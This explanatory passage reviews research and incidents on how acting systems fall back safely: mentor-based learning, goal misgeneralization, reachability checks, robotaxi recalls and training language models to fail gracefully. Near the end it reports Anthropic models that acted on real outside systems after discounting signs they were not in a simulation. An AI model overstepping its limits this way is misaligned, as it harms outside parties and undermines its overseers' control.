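For an agent that acts step by step, some mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Trying an action to find out doesn't help, because the agent can't switch afterwards. Refusing to try anything new doesn't solve the problem in general either, since the untried action may be the one that leads to high reward.

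Most theory of learning by trial and error avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, for instance because someone resets it periodically. Some of it judges the agent only on how well it does from its current state, so an agent stuck where every action is equally bad is counted as doing perfectly.

Plaut and colleagues give the agent a *mentor* instead. At any step the agent can ask, and the mentor shows what they would do in the current situation, or *state*. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and never observes its reward, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Since an agent in the real world will rarely meet exactly the same state twice, it must also be able to apply an answer to similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*. For avoiding catastrophe, it has the form

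|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state s, and L is a constant. Copying what the mentor did in a nearby state can increase the risk at most in proportion to the distance between the two states. For example, the mentor's advice on a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

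At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Choose a provisional action with an ordinary learning algorithm.
2. Look through the states stored from earlier requests for help, and find the nearest one in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is further away than a set threshold, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store it.
4. Otherwise take the provisional action, occasionally asking anyway so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

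Step 3 is OOD detection with a distance score, except that the agent measures the distance separately for each action, so a state can be familiar enough for braking but not for overtaking.

The guarantee concerns *regret*, the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same place. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret grows at every later step. Plaut and colleagues prove that over T steps, regret and the number of requests for help both grow more slowly than T. If the number of requests equaled the square root of T, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 times in a million (0.1%). Regret per step also shrinks, so in the long run the agent does almost as well as the mentor while rarely asking for help. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of states, where an agent with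 enough time can ask about every state.

The actual rate is much slower than a square root. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, both bounds grow like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With the constants set to 1 and the logarithm ignored, this gives:

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Steps until the agent asks at most 10% of the time |
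|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1 million |
| 10 | 0.95 | 10²² |

The number of steps grows exponentially with n because the agent has to ask about points spread throughout the state space, and each extra dimension multiplies the number of points. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of examples collected beforehand could improve the bounds considerably.

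The result has other limits. The agent needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect OOD detector. It must also observe its situation completely, and the mentor must always be available to answer before it acts. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, so it may be reckless if the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but they prove that an agent can learn safely in a world where mistakes can be permanent, provided it can recognise an unfamiliar state before acting in it.

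### Asking too late

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that Plaut co-wrote, shows how that last condition can fail. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test levels, where the agent often jumped over it and carried on to the right-hand wall. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in use. The agent stays skilful, so nothing looks wrong until the two goals require different actions.

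Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask for help from a second agent trained on the test levels. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking. In five of the methods, the agent asked for help when its probabilities for its next action showed that it was unsure. All five led to more coins than the agent collected alone. But the agent rarely asked when the coin first appeared in the wrong place. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, because it was confident about running right until that stopped working.

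Two other methods used an anomaly detector, one on the screen image and the other on the agent's internal features. The detector using internal features did clearly better than the action-based methods, while the one using screen images barely beat them. But asking for help at random moments also beat all the action-based methods and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because many came early, when the helper could still steer the agent to the coin.

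To find out how a good method would behave, they trained two policies for asking directly on the test levels, which a real operator couldn't do. Both did far better than every other method. The policy that took the screen as input asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other, which took only the agent's internal features, asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

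Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features didn't represent the coin at all. In training, running right always led to the coin, so the agent could succeed without detecting it. Li and colleagues' classifier had failed to separate dogs from cats for the same reason. The evidence is indirect, because nobody searched the features for the coin, but the conclusion explains why both confidence and anomaly scores missed the change. Plaut and colleagues' assumption of local generalization also depends on what the features represent. If they omit the coin, a level with the coin ahead and a level with the coin already behind can look almost identical, although the right actions differ. Local generalization then fails, and an agent that relies on distances between those features won't defer.

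A larger comparison reversed part of the result from CoinRun, which is a single game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, a set of 19 environments including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. YRC stands for "yield and request control", since the agent can hand control to the expert and take it back. The score subtracts a penalty for each step under the expert's control and combines results for several penalty levels.

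None of the 23 methods tested was best in more than 3 environments, and asking for help at random was again often hard to beat. Methods based on the agent's confidence significantly outperformed the anomaly detector in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas in CoinRun the detector had done better. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple confidence scores are often enough when a shift mainly affects how the agent should behave rather than how its surroundings look. They tested only one kind of anomaly detector, so the comparison may not hold for other kinds.

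The benchmark also helps to locate the weakness. An operator has to choose a threshold for asking before seeing the new environment. Danesh and colleagues chose theirs by simulating the problem in the training environment, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained one as the expert. These thresholds usually did about as well as thresholds chosen with access to the test environment. Replacing the threshold rule with a policy trained on the test environment made a bigger difference. Such policies did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments, which suggests that a single cut-off on a single score is too simple a rule for when to ask. In 15 environments, they worked better when they saw the raw observations than when they had only the agent's internal features or action probabilities, as in CoinRun. The experts in YRC-Bench are all programs, so the benchmark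 can't show how a person would cope with taking over halfway through a task.

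## Conservative action: falling back on something safe

A classifier that abstains changes nothing in the world, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps rolling if its software issues no command. For a system that acts, doing nothing is also an action, and sometimes the worst one available, so its designer has to choose a fallback for unfamiliar situations. The fallback can be a single action, such as braking, or a policy, such as finding a gap at the kerb and parking in it.

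### Keeping the fallback within reach

A fallback has to start early enough to work. A car travelling at motorway speed, for example, cannot brake in time if a wall is ten metres ahead. *Reachability analysis* identifies the states from which the fallback can still reach safety. Before each action, the system considers every state the action could lead to. It takes the action only if the fallback could bring it to safety from all of them. Otherwise, it starts the fallback immediately, which should still work because the previous action passed the same check.

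Suppose a car makes one decision per second, drives at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

v² / (2 × braking) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

With 60 metres of clear road in view, the car can hold its speed for another second, which uses 20 metres and leaves the 40 it needs to stop. If it can't see any further ahead by then, it has to brake. Speeding up to 25 metres per second would fail the check, because stopping from that speed takes 62.5 metres.

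The method is attractive for unfamiliar input because the car doesn't have to recognise what lies ahead, but it needs an accurate model of the car's own movement. On an icy road that halves the car's braking force, the car needs 80 metres to stop, and if the software doesn't detect the ice, the check will approve speeds that are too high. The method also assumes that the fallback's final state, here a stationary car, is safe.

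### Is stopping safe?

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs a fleet of driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and some replies came so late that the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

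The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. After the outage, it began giving information about power cuts to the whole fleet so that the cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively".

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticises the idea that a car can simply pause. The industry's standard on automated driving uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts, and thinks a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, shouldn't qualify. Smith would arguably class such a car as level 3, which relies on a human to take over, rather than level 4, which has to reach safety by itself.

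Smith also notes that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, and suspects that companies manage their queues of requests badly when they treat each car as independent. A reachability check has the same weakness if every car runs it alone, because a hundred stops can each pass the check and together block a road.

Pulling over keeps the lanes clear, but it can be worse than stopping. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved forward about 20 feet, dragging the pedestrian. According to the recall report Cruise filed the following month, its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and tried to pull out of traffic. A car has to understand its situation to choose between stopping and pulling over, but it may need a fallback because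 it doesn't understand its situation.

### Recalls in 2026

Waymo's 2026 recalls concern different situations from the power cut. The first involved flooding. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says that a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross, which is too weak a response.

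Another recall concerned cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car might fail to recognise the zone, or it might wrongly give priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, so that caution about one danger led it into another.

In November, Waymo recalled its cars again because they could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the recall filing, reports that the last three happened after a software update intended to reduce the problem.

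California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, despite corrective measures after similar incidents in May. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The recall covers all 4,488 cars, which are being kept off freeways while Waymo works on a remedy. This is also a fallback, but the operator applies it to the whole fleet. It works even if no car can recognise a closed lane, though it also rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well.

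Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, about junctions where police direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision involving a car that had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A cautious driver would assume that the last instruction still applied. Waymo had completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.

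### Learning which action is cautious

Engineers usually write fallbacks by hand, so they have to foresee the situations that need them. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) instead had a system learn for itself which actions are cautious. In their first task, the system sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn 1 point if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh, "ask for help", always earns 0.25, but nobody tells the system that this action is special. After training, the system receives pictures of clothing.

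An ordinary system estimates the reward for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. When shown clothing instead of digits, it asked for help less than 2% of the time, because it guesses whenever the estimated reward for any of the ten digits is higher than the estimate for asking. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks to predict the rewards, each with a different random start. The networks made similar predictions for digits, but their predictions for clothing often differed. They all predicted a reward of 0.25 for asking for help, because asking had always earned that amount.

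The method repeatedly draws N of these networks, finds the k under which the current policy would do worst, and improves the policy against those. Suppose three networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 for calling a shoe a "3", and asking for help earns 0.25. A system that goes by the average would guess "3", because the average is 0.47, while one that guards against the worst case would ask for help, because the lowest prediction is 0.1.

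When the policy was optimised separately for each image, using the worst of 20 networks, the system asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures, 68% of letters and 2% of ordinary digits. Most of the letters it didn't ask about resembled digits, such as "o" and "s". When one policy was optimised for all the clothing pictures together, the system asked for help on only 29% of them. The worst network was then the one with the lowest average reward over the whole set, and it might not predict a low reward for any particular picture.

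The cautious action can also depend on the situation. In another version, a signal in the input showed whether help was available, and asking when it wasn't carried the heaviest penalty. The system never asked when help was unavailable, and instead moved towards guesses that lost little if wrong.

This kind of caution requires plenty of ordinary training data. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added a little noise to the rewards and trained the networks on 1% of the digits, guarding against the worst case no longer made the system cautious. The networks had too little data to learn that asking for help gives a reliable reward, so asking looked as uncertain as every other action.

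The last task was a simple driving game. The car earned points for distance and lost points for hitting obstacles, losing more at higher speeds. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When they later appeared on the road, ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed, because nothing in training had shown that a collision on the road was bad. But some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditches, and policies that guarded against the worst case among the networks drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

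These policies were cautious about how bad an event would be, but the method assumes that the system already knows what its actions will do. In the paper's opening example, a car encounters snow for the first time, and part of the problem is that its tyres lose their grip. Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and leave uncertainty about the effects of actions to later work. Their implementation also stores a separate entry for every state, which is impossible for a real car.

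### Learning when to give up

Language models learn many of their skills by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each attempt and rewards success. That scoring rewards guessing, as the discussion of abstention explained. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, add a third outcome:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Success | 1 |
| Fallback | c, between 0 and 1 |
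| Error | 0 |

An attempt that succeeds with probability p scores p on average, so falling back is better when p is below c. Setting c = 0.8 is equivalent to the earlier scoring (1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −4 for a mistake), with 4 added to each score and the result divided by 5. The fallback can be more than an abstention, such as restoring a database to its previous state or handing the task to another model.

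The obvious way to train on these rewards is with a *policy gradient* method, in which the model tries each task several times and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. Arora and colleagues tested this in a maze where an agent could either reach a goal or walk down an open passage to a safe square. With a fallback reward of 0.4, two standard methods soon produced agents that always went to the safe square, even though every maze could be solved.

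A beginner that solves one maze in ten earns 0.1 on average by trying and 0.4 by giving up, so training pushes it towards giving up before it has learned to solve mazes. Once there, it gets stuck. Consider a simple policy that falls back 99.9% of the time and succeeds 0.1% of the time. The push towards success is the chance of success times its advantage over the average reward:

0.001 × (1 − 0.4006) ≈ 0.0006

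Success is worth far more than falling back, but it is so rare that training hardly reinforces it. Lowering the fallback reward, c, didn't solve the problem. With one method, a c of 0.3 or more always led to collapse, while at 0.1 the agent almost stopped falling back.

The paper's method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

A logarithm is steepest near zero, so a small increase in the chance of success raises it more when success is rare. For the same stuck policy, the push towards success is now about 0.6, a thousand times stronger. The second term penalises errors but not fallbacks, so falling back still scores better than making an error on tasks that the model can't do.

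The logarithms also change which behaviour is best. If attempts at a task succeed half the time and c = 0.8, the model maximises average reward by always falling back. It maximises the new objective by attempting the task 40% of the time, which keeps it practising but produces an error in 20% of cases.

Arora and colleagues trained small language models on mathematics problems. Each problem ended with an instruction that set how cautious the model should be. On AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the larger model made errors on 79.1% of problems when told to attempt everything. When told to be careful (c = 0.8), it made errors on 8.9%, and its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so most of the answers it no longer gave had been wrong.

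The careful model was still less reliable than c = 0.8 suggests. With errors on 79.1% of problems, the model could have solved at most 20.9% in its bold setting, and so at most 17.8% in its careful one. At least a third of its answers in the careful setting were therefore wrong, even though falling back is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 80%. This may be partly because the objective allows some attempts below the threshold, and partly because the model is overconfident on hard problems.

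In the game Minesweeper, caution improved performance. The player uncovers squares on a grid and loses immediately on uncovering a mine. Surviving to the last turn without clearing the board counted as a fallback. The model trained with c = 0.5 won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, while a model trained only to win won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to survive leads the model to safer positions, where finishing the game is easier. The model trained only to win made most of its errors late in the game, when it was likely to fail anyway and had nothing to lose from a reckless move. A standard policy gradient method with the same fallback reward never hit a mine and never won.

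The caution learned on mathematics partly carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the set of unanswerable questions described earlier, the model's F₁ score rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a standard instruction-tuned model of the same size. F₁ is high only if the model abstains on most unanswerable questions and rarely on others. Some of the rise may come from the prompt's wording. Arora and colleagues told the model to "avoid guessing" at the higher setting, and Kirichenko and colleagues had found that a prompt alone can improve abstention.

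Arora and colleagues didn't test coding agents or long tasks, and they studied only training in which the model learns from its own fresh attempts. They also note that a good fallback can be hard to specify and may differ greatly between fields. The method can teach a model when to use a fallback, but someone still has to decide which outcomes should receive the reward c. If Cruise's engineers had rewarded pulling over, training would have reinforced the wrong manoeuvre.

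### Language-model agents in unclear situations

Developers' published documents also describe the caution they want from models. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the disruption of asking the user a question, which resembles the rule for deferral. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 calls for special care before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. It says it is better for a model to report that it can't do a task than to get around a safeguard. It also says models should be especially careful about concluding that a situation isn't real, and should consider what would be at stake if it were.

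Anthropic's models didn't always fall back on something safe. In September 2026, the company published an assessment of incidents in which models in security tests had acted on real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. They discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless and misaligned, though it found no attempt by the models to hide it.

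A model doesn't have to be sure that its surroundings are real before it stops. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance of a simulation, and the next step gains 1 point in a simulation but costs 100 if the systems are real. On average the step earns

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1

points, so the model should stop and ask. Stopping is usually a better fallback for a software agent than for a car, because a paused test blocks no traffic. An agent halfway through changing a database may need to undo its changes first.
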